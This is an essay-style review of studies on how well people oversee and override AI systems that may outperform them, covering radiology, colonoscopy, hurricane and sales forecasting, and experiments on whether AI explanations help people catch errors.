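An ideal reasoner has b = d = 1. The estimate for d was close to 1, but b was lower, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight. This can't explain the harm by itself, because a radiologist who adjusts too little still moves in the right direction. The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they already knew, although both came from the same X-ray.

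Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who notices a faint shadow puts the chance at 30%. The AI also reports 30%, because of the same shadow. Its report adds no new evidence, so she should stay at 30%. If she treats the report as independent evidence, she will go up to 62%. If she gives that evidence only half weight, she will still go up to 46%, so the AI can mislead her even when she gives it too little weight.

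*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a separate experiment in which people also gave AI recommendations too little weight. Hospitals cannot easily predict which doctors will benefit from AI assistance either. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed 140 radiologists from the Agarwal experiment across 15 diagnostic tasks. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict whether assistance would help a radiologist.

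Doctors and AI systems also tend to struggle with the same cases. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) reports an experiment with 69 physicians in which the cases that the AI got wrong were harder for them even when they did not see its prediction. A doctor's overall accuracy therefore overstates how many of the AI's errors she would catch.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

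Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the advice is wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, an accuracy of 70%. The experiment used no real AI system, so it did not test advice from one that outperforms radiologists.

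These figures are complete enough to apply the override condition.

| Readers | Right when the suggestion was wrong (h) | Wrong when the suggestion was right (f) | Errors fixed, of 12 | Right answers spoiled, of 28 | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 2.4 | 5.7 | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 3.0 | 5.2 | 64% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 5.5 | 5.0 | 71% |

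Readers who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70%. Only the very experienced group did better, by about half a mammogram in 40. Experience more than doubled the share of wrong suggestions that readers corrected but hardly changed the share of right suggestions that they replaced with wrong answers, so experienced readers were better at telling good suggestions from bad ones and not just more suspicious. But if 90% of the suggestions had been right and the very experienced readers had behaved in the same way, they would not have done better than by accepting every suggestion. To do better, they would have had to replace fewer than about 5% of the right suggestions with wrong answers.

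In a smaller experiment, the AI's false alarms did not sway very experienced readers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers examine 20 brain scans with and without an AI system's markings. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 19 in 30 to 7 in 30. For very experienced readers it stayed at 19 in 30. One possible reason the result differs from the mammogram study's is that a mark on a scan shows readers where to check, which a suggested rating does not. The experiment was designed to measure how the AI's mistakes influence readers, and it does not establish that the AI was better than they were.

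Doctors who change an answer after seeing AI advice are not always deferring to it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their readings of mammograms after seeing AI output. When they changed the rating, their reasons were split about equally between the AI pointing out something they had missed, trusting the AI more than their first judgment, and other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. The residents who found something new could have been following the AI's reasons, but those who only became more confident had probably learned nothing about the image.

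Showing doctors where a model was looking did little to protect them from biased advice in an experiment that Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023. They gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked about three possible causes. Without AI, the clinicians got 73% right. When they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, which, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. When they also saw images highlighting the areas behind each prediction, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, and the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant. The highlights often fell on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease, but most clinicians evidently did not take this as a reason to reject the advice.

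Image explanations may add little to AI advice that is already useful. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's predictions. Adding highlighted images raised it only to 88.5%, a further increase that could easily be chance. The gain from the predictions does not show whether the AI alone would have been more accurate than the neurosurgeons.

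### Diagnosis with a language model

Access to GPT-4 did not clearly improve doctors' diagnoses in Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, even though language models can give reasons in words and answer questions. In the study, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases using either their usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. The median scores were 74% without the model and 76% with it. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* gives the adjusted difference as 2 points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8.

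GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than physicians working without it, but physicians who had access to it gained little of that advantage. The comparison somewhat favors the model. It was exploratory, and researchers rather than busy doctors wrote the model's instructions. Each patient had already been examined and the relevant facts written down, whereas a doctor at the bedside has to decide what to ask and what to look for. But GPT-4 is several generations old, and better models have probably widened the gap on written cases.

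The same review describes a more encouraging later trial, in which 92 physicians worked through five cases about treatment rather than diagnosis. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case. Doctors may find a model's suggestions more useful for treatment decisions, since there are often several reasonable plans and a doctor can adopt one good point without accepting the rest. But the 6.5-point difference is between doctors with and without the model, so it doesn't show whether doctors using GPT-4 did better than GPT-4 alone.

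### Overrides in a working hospital system

Participants in an experiment know that their mistakes won't hurt anyone, but Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied real decisions about pulmonary embolism. This is a blood clot in the lungs that kills more than 30% of untreated patients. Their data cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists at one American hospital system, which introduced an AI program between 2019 and 2022. The program moves suspicious scans to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert with the suspected clot highlighted.

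Radiologists agreed with the program 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it flagged one. They rejected about 30% of its flags in the first year but about 12% by the second, and the rate then levelled off.

The study does not show whether the program was better than the radiologists, because nobody had independently established which scans showed clots. The program probably raises far fewer false alarms than earlier programs for this kind of scan, which caught 88% of clots and correctly cleared 86% of patients without one. About one scan in ten shows a clot, so a program with that record would flag roughly 21% of scans, while this one flagged 10.66%.

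For the same reason, the fall in overrides could be good or bad. Radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, they may have stopped checking them carefully, or the hospital may have encouraged them to agree for fear of missed diagnoses. Suppose 12 of every 100 flags are false. A perfect overseer would reject those 12, while someone who rejected 12 flags at random would have the same override rate but would probably let ten or eleven of the false ones through. To find out whether radiologists had learned which flags to trust, specialists who can't see the AI's output could re-read a sample of flagged scans from each year. Radiologists had learned something if they stopped rejecting true flags but still rejected false ones, and were only deferring more if both kinds of rejection fell equally.

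Follow-up scans give only weak evidence of who was right when a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the program had not flagged. Some of these patients had another scan within 30 days, and on 54% of the new scans the radiologist and the program agreed there was no clot. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. Death rates hardly changed after the program was introduced, and neither did the share of scans on which radiologists diagnosed a clot, which was 10.11% before and 10.25% afterwards.

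By the fifth year, a typical radiologist rejected no flags, while those at the 95th percentile rejected about half. Part of this difference must be chance, because the median radiologist read only 5.4 of these scans a month and so would have seen about seven flags a year. Someone who rejects 12% of flags on average would reject none of seven about 40% of the time.

The program's usage records also suggest that radiologists disagree with it for different reasons. Those who hovered over the highlighted image for about a quarter of alerts accepted 91% of flags. Acceptance was 81% both among those who hovered for only 8% of alerts and among those who hovered for 45%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who rarely hovered were bypassing the program, while those who hovered most were scrutinising it. An override rate that counts both groups in the same way is a poor measure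 of the quality of oversight.

### Does using AI erode skill?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can draw a box around a possible growth on the live video. It can't steer the camera or clean the bowel wall, so it can't do the whole task, let alone outperform doctors at it.

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published the best-known evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI. As Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*, they used records from four Polish centres between September 2021 and March 2022. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 but still did some colonoscopies without it, and the researchers compared these with colonoscopies from before then. The share in which experienced doctors found at least one adenoma fell by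 about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%. One of the researchers, Marcin Romańczyk, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that over-reliance on AI might be part of the explanation.

A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other explanations. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. The study also did not follow the doctors to see whether the effect lasted.

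van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, replied that doctors may reasonably practise a task less when a tool does it reliably. They could spend the attention on other things, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel. This becomes unsafe when a hospital fails to preserve the abilities its doctors need if the tool fails or misleads them. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov were more worried. In a letter in the same issue, they cited a study of eye movements in which doctors using AI scanned less of the picture and more often mistook normal tissue for polyps. They suspected that doctors were looking for the AI's boxes instead of for polyps.

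Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori answered that their study had generated a hypothesis, not settled the question. They also pointed out that if doctors who often use AI do worse without it, a trial that compares their AI-assisted and unassisted colonoscopies will exaggerate the software's benefit. For example, a doctor might find adenomas in 28% of patients both before she starts using the software and while using it. If relying on it cut her unassisted rate to 22%, the software would appear to add 6 percentage points.

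Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

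| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant improvement was among inexperienced doctors while they were using AI. This improvement did not clearly last after they stopped using the software, so they had probably not learned much from it.

Both studies can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other colonoscopies when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that skill may recover once doctors stop using the software. The Norwegian trial is also too small to rule out a substantial loss. For experienced doctors, its confidence interval includes a fall of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

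In a three-year study, Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' detection of adenomas without AI held steady after AI was introduced, and that the doctors who were already best at finding adenomas improved faster. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. But Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may improve with practice over so long a period, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI.

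Catching a system's errors takes skill, so doctors are likely to catch fewer of them as their skill fades. Suppose the software misses ten of every 100 polyps and a careful doctor finds six of those ten, leaving four undetected. If she gets worse at searching and finds only four, six go undetected, a 50% increase even though the software has not changed. In the override formula, her h has fallen from 0.6 to 0.4. She is unlikely to notice, because nobody tells her about the polyps that both she and the software missed.

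If the software missed only one polyp in 1,000, patients would lose little when their doctor got worse at finding polyps. But someone would still have to notice when the software failed on a new camera or an unusual group of patients. The Polish and Norwegian studies counted what doctors found without AI, so they didn't directly measure how many of the AI's mistakes doctors caught.

Trainees could be worse off, because they may never acquire the skill. The very experienced readers in the mammogram study fixed more than twice as many errors as the novices, and they had presumably learned to read mammograms mostly without AI. The Go teacher Ryu Dong-wan worries about the same thing in children who get the answer from a program too soon. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling practice with the AI switched off and separately checking how well doctors perform with and without it. A hospital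 that ran these checks would learn whether it has a problem before the software fails.

### Where doctors and AI did better together

Results are best when doctors don't have to combine every AI prediction with their own opinion. In a Swedish breast-screening trial, software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read each low-risk mammogram and two read each high-risk one, whereas normally two read every mammogram. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* reports that this method found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under normal screening, and reduced the radiologists' workload by 44.3%. The trial shows that radiologists with AI can outperform radiologists without it, but it did not test the software alone.

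Leibig and colleagues (2022), whom Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite, did make that comparison, using past mammograms. The software decided the cases it was most certain about and left the rest to a radiologist, and together they outperformed either alone. Agarwal and colleagues similarly concluded from their X-ray data that most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. This is because of the radiologists' mistakes, and many more cases would go to the pair if radiologists could combine the evidence properly. An ideal combination of AI and radiologist would rank a patient with a condition above one without it 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the AI alone.

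The inexperienced Norwegian doctors also did better with AI than without it, even though they weighed its output themselves. A box on the screen shows a doctor where to look, and she can usually dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds. As with the ring of stones in Go, she can check a particular claim even if she couldn't find every such case on her own.

In each of these settings, either people and software each took the cases that suited them, or the doctor could quickly check the software's findings. The doctors also added something, such as clinical history, control of the camera or better judgment on difficult images. None of the systems was clearly superhuman at the whole task, so these results don't show that a doctor could improve on a superhuman system.

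Dividing up the cases also gives doctors fewer chances to override the software, since they can't correct its mistakes on scans they never see. The Swedish trial had at least one radiologist read every mammogram. A hospital that let software clear scans alone would need to send a random sample of those scans to specialists, without telling the specialists what the software had concluded, to find out what it was missing.

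## How forecasters use models that outperform them

Hurricane forecasters who override a model find out within five days whether they were right, whereas a doctor who overrides an AI diagnosis may never learn. Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts the position of each storm's centre and the strength of its winds up to 120 hours ahead. After the season, it checks these official forecasts, and those of the models its forecasters consulted, against what the storms did.

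### What forecasters add to the models

Conventional weather models start from current conditions and solve the equations of the atmosphere on supercomputers. A new run often finishes too late for the next forecast, so forecasters take the previous run and shift it to match a storm's current position. They also use consensus aids, which combine several models. One of these, HCCA, weights each model by its past performance and corrects its usual biases.

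Errors in official track forecasts one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75% over the past two decades or so, according to *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). Most of that improvement came from the models. From 2023 to 2025, official forecasts of Atlantic tracks were about 5% more skilful than the best conventional model. They were only about as accurate as the best consensus aids, which average model forecasts automatically, so forecasters were adding little accuracy to those averages.

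Forecasters did add steadiness, since official forecasts change less from one to the next than HCCA's do. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) explains that forecasters knowingly give up some accuracy for that steadiness, because officials can't easily plan an evacuation around a track that swings back and forth. Forecasters also had smaller errors than the models when storms strengthened very quickly, although that comparison covers mostly years before AI models arrived.

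### Models that learn from past weather

GraphCast, which DeepMind published in 2023, takes the state of the global atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts temperature, wind, pressure and humidity six hours ahead. It repeats this step, using its own predictions as input, to forecast ten days ahead. The AIFS model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts works similarly. DeepMind's later hurricane model starts from the European centre's snapshot of the atmosphere, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). The model learned from weather data going back to 1940 and from records of past hurricanes.

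These models compute forecasts from a very large set of learned weights instead of solving physical equations. A forecaster may see in the output that a storm turns north as an area of high pressure weakens, but the connection between the two lies in those weights. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, told Michigan Public (2025) that the models find patterns "that a person could not extract on their own". In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says researchers are working on ways to show forecasters why a model gave its answer, and he expects a fuller account in a few years.

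### The hurricane record

The NHC first used AI models in its operations in 2025. The table gives average errors for Atlantic storms that year, converted from the figures of Cangialosi and colleagues.

| Forecast | Track, 1 day ahead | Track, 3 days ahead | Track, 5 days ahead | Wind speed, 3 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 49 km | 123 km | 321 km | 27 km/h |
| Official NHC | 58 km | 151 km | 312 km | 27 km/h |
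| HCCA consensus | 58 km | 162 km | 301 km | 33 km/h |
| European physics model | 70 km | 190 km | 323 km | 55 km/h |
| American physics model (GFS) | 85 km | 238 km | 671 km | 48 km/h |

DeepMind's three-day track error was 18% lower than the official forecast's. In the eastern Pacific, its four-day error was 27% lower. Hogsett describes the official forecast as more skilful than any individual model, but the NHC's own report contradicts this for tracks in 2025.

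Blaming forecasters for not copying DeepMind is a little unfair, because nobody knew before the season that a new model would come first. The official forecast also beat the consensus aids at most lead times in 2025, possibly because forecasters could consult DeepMind, which the NHC added to some of its consensus aids only in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*.

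Hindsight explains less of the gap in 2026. Up to 6 September, DeepMind's model again had the lowest track errors across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, with errors as much as 30% below the official forecast's at five days. Most of the hurricanes were in the Pacific, and the Atlantic had only one all season, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026).

Forecasters did better on wind speed. In the eastern Pacific in 2025, the official forecast beat DeepMind's at every lead time, and its error was 19% lower at three days. In the Atlantic, the two were about equal, except that the official forecast was clearly better 12 hours ahead. Forecasters sometimes have fresh measurements from aircraft flying through the storm, which would help most at short range, but the records don't show how much of the advantage came from these measurements. By September 2026, HCCA was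 beating both on wind speed, so an automatic formula can also correct models' biases.

A forecaster can sometimes improve on the best model by averaging it with a worse one, because their errors partly cancel. If two models have unrelated errors and no bias, a simple average beats the better model as long as the worse one's average squared error is less than three times as large. For three-day forecasts, the European physics model's errors were about 1.5 times as large as DeepMind's, and the GFS's were about 1.9 times as large. Squared, those ratios are 2.4 and 3.7. By this rough estimate, averaging DeepMind's model with the European model would improve the forecast, but averaging it with the GFS would make it worse. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because DeepMind's model starts from the European centre's snapshot and may share its mistakes.

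### Two storms that forecasters staked on DeepMind

In October 2025 the NHC forecast that Hurricane Melissa, then a Category 1 storm, would reach Category 5, the top of the scale. It had never forecast a Category 5 so early in a storm's growth. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that forecasters relied largely on DeepMind's model. Melissa reached Category 5 and devastated Jamaica. The GFS had wrongly forecast that the storm would turn away sooner.

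A year later, conventional models predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards Louisiana or Mississippi, while DeepMind's predicted Florida. NHC forecasters stayed close to DeepMind's forecast from the start but did not fully match it. On 7 October, the official track still lay west of DeepMind's, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026). Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, two days later.

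The NHC's director, Michael Brennan, said the choice was made because the physics models were inconsistent and DeepMind had a good record. He did not claim to know why DeepMind's track was right. His forecasters departed from DeepMind on the storm's strength, and Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026) reports that the official forecast of strength was 20% to 40% more accurate.

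### Can forecasters tell when an AI model will fail?

Forecasters can use a flawed model if it fails in the same way every time. In 2025 AIFS predicted hurricane tracks very well but had no skill at predicting wind speed, because it made hurricanes too weak. One cause is that it was trained to keep its average error small. Suppose a storm is equally likely to be in either of two places, with winds of 200 km/h where it is and 40 km/h where it isn't. A forecast of 120 km/h in both places has the smallest average squared error, but it matches neither possible outcome. The training data were also too coarse to show the strongest winds. DeepMind avoided the problem by training its model on recorded hurricane strengths as well.

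A forecaster who knows about this bias can correct AIFS without understanding any particular forecast. The European centre added an automatic correction in August 2026, which cut the error to a third of its previous size when tested on the 2025 season.

Forecasters get less warning of other failures. DeepMind's track forecasts for Hurricane Simon, in the eastern Pacific in 2026, were poor. Its forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, near Hawaii, were the most accurate overall but kept shifting, and Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. According to Infobae, the meteorologist Michael Lowry told NPR that nobody knows why AI models are right or wrong.

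Disagreement between models can show that a forecast is uncertain, but not which model is wrong. Physics models disagreed with DeepMind's model about the track of Isaias, and a forecaster who rejected DeepMind's track for that reason would have replaced a good forecast with a bad one.

Unprecedented weather is a particular worry with AI models because they learn from the past. The equations in a physics model still apply to a storm stronger than any on record, while an AI model has to extrapolate from weaker ones. Hurricane Melissa doesn't show whether AI models can do this well, because there had been Category 5 hurricanes before. Forecasters can recognise that a storm is outside the historical range and be careful, but they can't tell from that alone whether the model's track is too far east or its winds are too weak.

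### Sales forecasts

Companies have long let staff adjust statistical forecasts. In *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) collected 66,068 forecasts of product sales from three manufacturers and a retailer. Software made the initial forecasts by extrapolating past sales. Staff then met to discuss promotions, customers and other news, and changed 19% of the forecasts. The software was far from superhuman, and at the retailer it was less accurate than assuming that sales would stay the same.

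An adjustment helps if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the size needed. If the software predicts 100 sales and the true figure is 120, any adjusted forecast between 100 and 140 is an improvement. The table shows how the staff's adjustments did. "Small" and "large" mean below and above the median size for that kind of adjustment.

| Adjustment | Average error before | Average error after | Small changes in the right direction | Large changes in the right direction |
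|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1% | 39.6% | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9% | 26.6% | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, upward | 32.1% | 64.9% | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, downward | 40.9% | 28.5% | 77% | 82% |

Downward adjustments improved accuracy everywhere, but upward ones reduced it on average. Fildes and colleagues attribute this to optimism. The manufacturers' median error fell slightly even after upward adjustments, so a minority of huge overestimates explains part of the harm.

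*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), the published version of the study, reports that larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy and smaller ones often damaged it. Small adjustments gain little even when they are usually right. A manufacturer's planner who raises a forecast by 20 units and is right 55% of the time gains 20 units of accuracy in 55 cases out of 100 and loses 20 in the other 45, an average gain of two units. At the retailer, where small upward adjustments were right only 36% of the time, the same planner would lose nearly six units on average.

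The researchers suggest that planners make large changes when they have reliable information, such as news of a promotion, and small ones when they have little more than a hunch. Software that uses only past sales can't predict a promotion. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it directly, because they used the size of a change as a stand-in for the quality of the information. They cite experiments in which adjustments helped when people had reliable news of a coming event, and in which people without any news still adjusted, apparently because they saw patterns in random variation.

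Having news isn't enough, though. Even among the retailer's large upward adjustments, 39% went the wrong way.

### Forecasting world events

On the website Metaculus, people and AI systems give probabilities for events such as election results. An AI system reportedly won one of the site's seasonal cups in 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part in who wins. Metaculus ran a bigger test from January to April 2026, with 173 bots and 297 scored questions, and its professional forecasters finished narrowly ahead of the bots.

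Some earlier papers that claimed AI had already matched good human forecasters used questions whose answers were known, so a system that searches for news could come across the answer by accident. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes one such paper, which compared Brier scores, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The AI scored 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952, where lower is better, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI's probabilities and not the crowd's. Before recalibration, the AI scored 0.0999, which was worse than the crowd.

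Contests between people and bots don't show whether a person using a bot would beat either one alone. Metaculus could test this by recording a person's probability, showing her the bot's, and then comparing the score of her revised probability with the bot's score. She would be most likely to help on questions where she has information that the bot doesn't, as a diplomat might if she had heard that talks were about to collapse. She would probably add less on most public questions, where she and the bot have access to the same news.

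### What the model hasn't been told

The planner who knows about a promotion doesn't need to understand exponential smoothing, the method behind much of the sales software. She only has to know that the software had no information about the promotion and estimate the promotion's effect, which is much easier than finding a flaw in a superhuman system's reasoning. She can decide when to override the system by asking whether it already had the information. The information may have reached the system indirectly, however. If the shop runs the same promotion every December, past sales already reflect it, and adjusting for it would count it twice, as the radiologists did with a shadow that they and the AI had both detected.

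This kind of advantage tends not to last. The company can put its promotions calendar into the software, and the NHC regularly shares its observations with Google so that Google can correct the model's errors. These changes improve the forecasts but leave people with less to add.

A forecaster who understood a model's reasoning could correct it even without extra information. The hurricane record contains no clear case of anyone doing this with DeepMind. Forecasters chose it because of its results, and they improved on its wind speeds using other models, experience and sometimes new measurements. The NHC could learn more by having forecasters record whether each departure from DeepMind was due to a new observation, a known bias or a doubt about how it was handling the storm, and then scoring each kind of departure separately. Departures based on such doubts would matter most for a storm stronger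 than any on record, when the forecaster and the model might have the same measurements and no similar case to learn from.

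## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch AI errors

In experiments on tasks other than hurricane forecasting, explanations have usually made people accept more of an AI system's advice without making them much better at telling when it is wrong. Hurricane forecasters can't yet see why an AI model predicted a particular track. If they could, they might find it easier to reject a bad one, since wrong answers should often come with weak reasons.

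### Good arguments for wrong answers

By 2020 several studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its recommendations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the AI alone would have done better than people with its help in all the studies it reviewed, with one possible exception. In one study, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time by themselves and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Someone who accepted more of its advice without reading the explanations would also have improved.

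Bansal and colleagues used AI systems that were about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text in a review or a written argument of up to two sentences for a logic question.

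On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not improve accuracy further. For beer reviews, accuracy was 89% when people saw only the AI's confidence and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and, for beer reviews and logic questions, to lower it when the AI was wrong. On the logic questions, this harm may have arisen because the researchers had written a supporting argument for every option, so participants who received a wrong recommendation also read a competent case for it.

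Explanations did help people reject wrong advice about book reviews, where most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy. The researchers suggest that participants saw these obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less.

The researchers also tried explaining both possible answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. On each set of reviews, the less confident half of the recommendations contained seven of the AI's eight mistakes. Participants disagreed with the AI more often in that half, but their accuracy did not clearly improve. Of the 25 recommendations in that half, 18 were right, so people still had to work out which ones to reject.

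### When checking is cheaper than solving

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that people often choose not to check advice because checking takes as much effort as doing the task. They tested this by asking 731 people to find which of a maze's four possible exits was correct. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted, and this path went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

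In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, on a 50 by 50 grid, people accepted wrong exits less often when they were shown the path. Finding a way through a maze that size takes a long time, but checking whether a highlighted line crosses a wall is fairly quick. When the researchers gave the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people did no better than with no explanation.

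Over-reliance also fell when the reward for a correct answer rose from one cent to 50 cents. In a small trial where the highlighted path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit. People evidently don't defer to an AI when they can plainly see it is wrong.

But the experiment guaranteed that every wrong answer came with a visible error. Vasconcelos and colleagues compare the highlighted path to the moves a chess engine predicts will follow its recommendation, but an engine's mistaken line still consists of legal moves. The engine has usually missed a strong reply, so that reply doesn't appear in the line. When KataGo failed to defend its threatened ring of stones, for example, its predicted continuation probably didn't show the opponent capturing the ring.

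*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that, in general, an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. A maze is hard to solve, but once someone draws the path, it is easy to check. A Lean proof is useful to a mathematician for the same reason. Highlighting the words that led an AI to call a review fake shows the reader something about the AI, but not whether the review is fake. Such explanations may still help engineers debug a system.

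Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation made the answer easy to verify.

| Could people verify the answer from the explanation? | Tasks | Tasks where person and AI together beat either alone |
|---|---|---|
| No | 24 | 3, where they also did so without explanations |
| Yes | 5 | 5 |

The split is striking, but it may look cleaner than it is because Fok and Weld were classifying studies whose results were already known. They also accept that verification is a matter of degree. If the AI's path through a maze crosses a wall, the person can see that the route is wrong but not which exit is right, and may still have to solve the maze.

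### What the averages show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the meta-analysis of 106 experiments that Recchia and colleagues cite. It reports effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A g of −0.23 means the combination scored a little under a quarter of a standard deviation worse.

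| Comparison | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against the human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the human was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Explanations made no significant difference to these results, and neither did showing the AI's confidence.

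Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. In one study they cite, the AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so out of 100 pictures they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors. People looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they overruled it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Anyone overseeing a superhuman system is, like the people judging reviews, worse at the task than the AI.

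In October 2026 the same team published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and checked small samples of the agents' work. Hardly any of the 420 papers were in the earlier analysis. Humans working with AI again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons because most of the experiments never tested the AI by itself. Its confidence interval, −0.52 to −0.18, overlaps with the one from the earlier analysis, so people have not clearly become worse at working with AI.

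This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over humans working alone. The researchers call this result exploratory. Bansal's objection also applies, because a person who performs worse than the AI will gain from anything that makes her accept more of its advice.

### Explanations from language models

A language model can produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a large controlled experiment in which participants answered questions with a model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong, while links to sources helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

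| What came with the wrong answer | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Explanation only | 17.2% |
| Neither explanation nor sources | 21.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% |
| Sources only | 31.8% |

These percentages are estimates of h. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who corrects 17.2% of its errors will be less accurate than the model alone if they also change more than 1.9% of its right answers to wrong ones. With sources, people correct 31.8% of the errors and the limit rises to 3.5%, which is still small.

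*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found similar results when people checked data that an AI tool had extracted from documents. Explanations written by a language model made checking quick but made people less likely to notice errors. Early evidence suggested that this problem was worse for complex answers.

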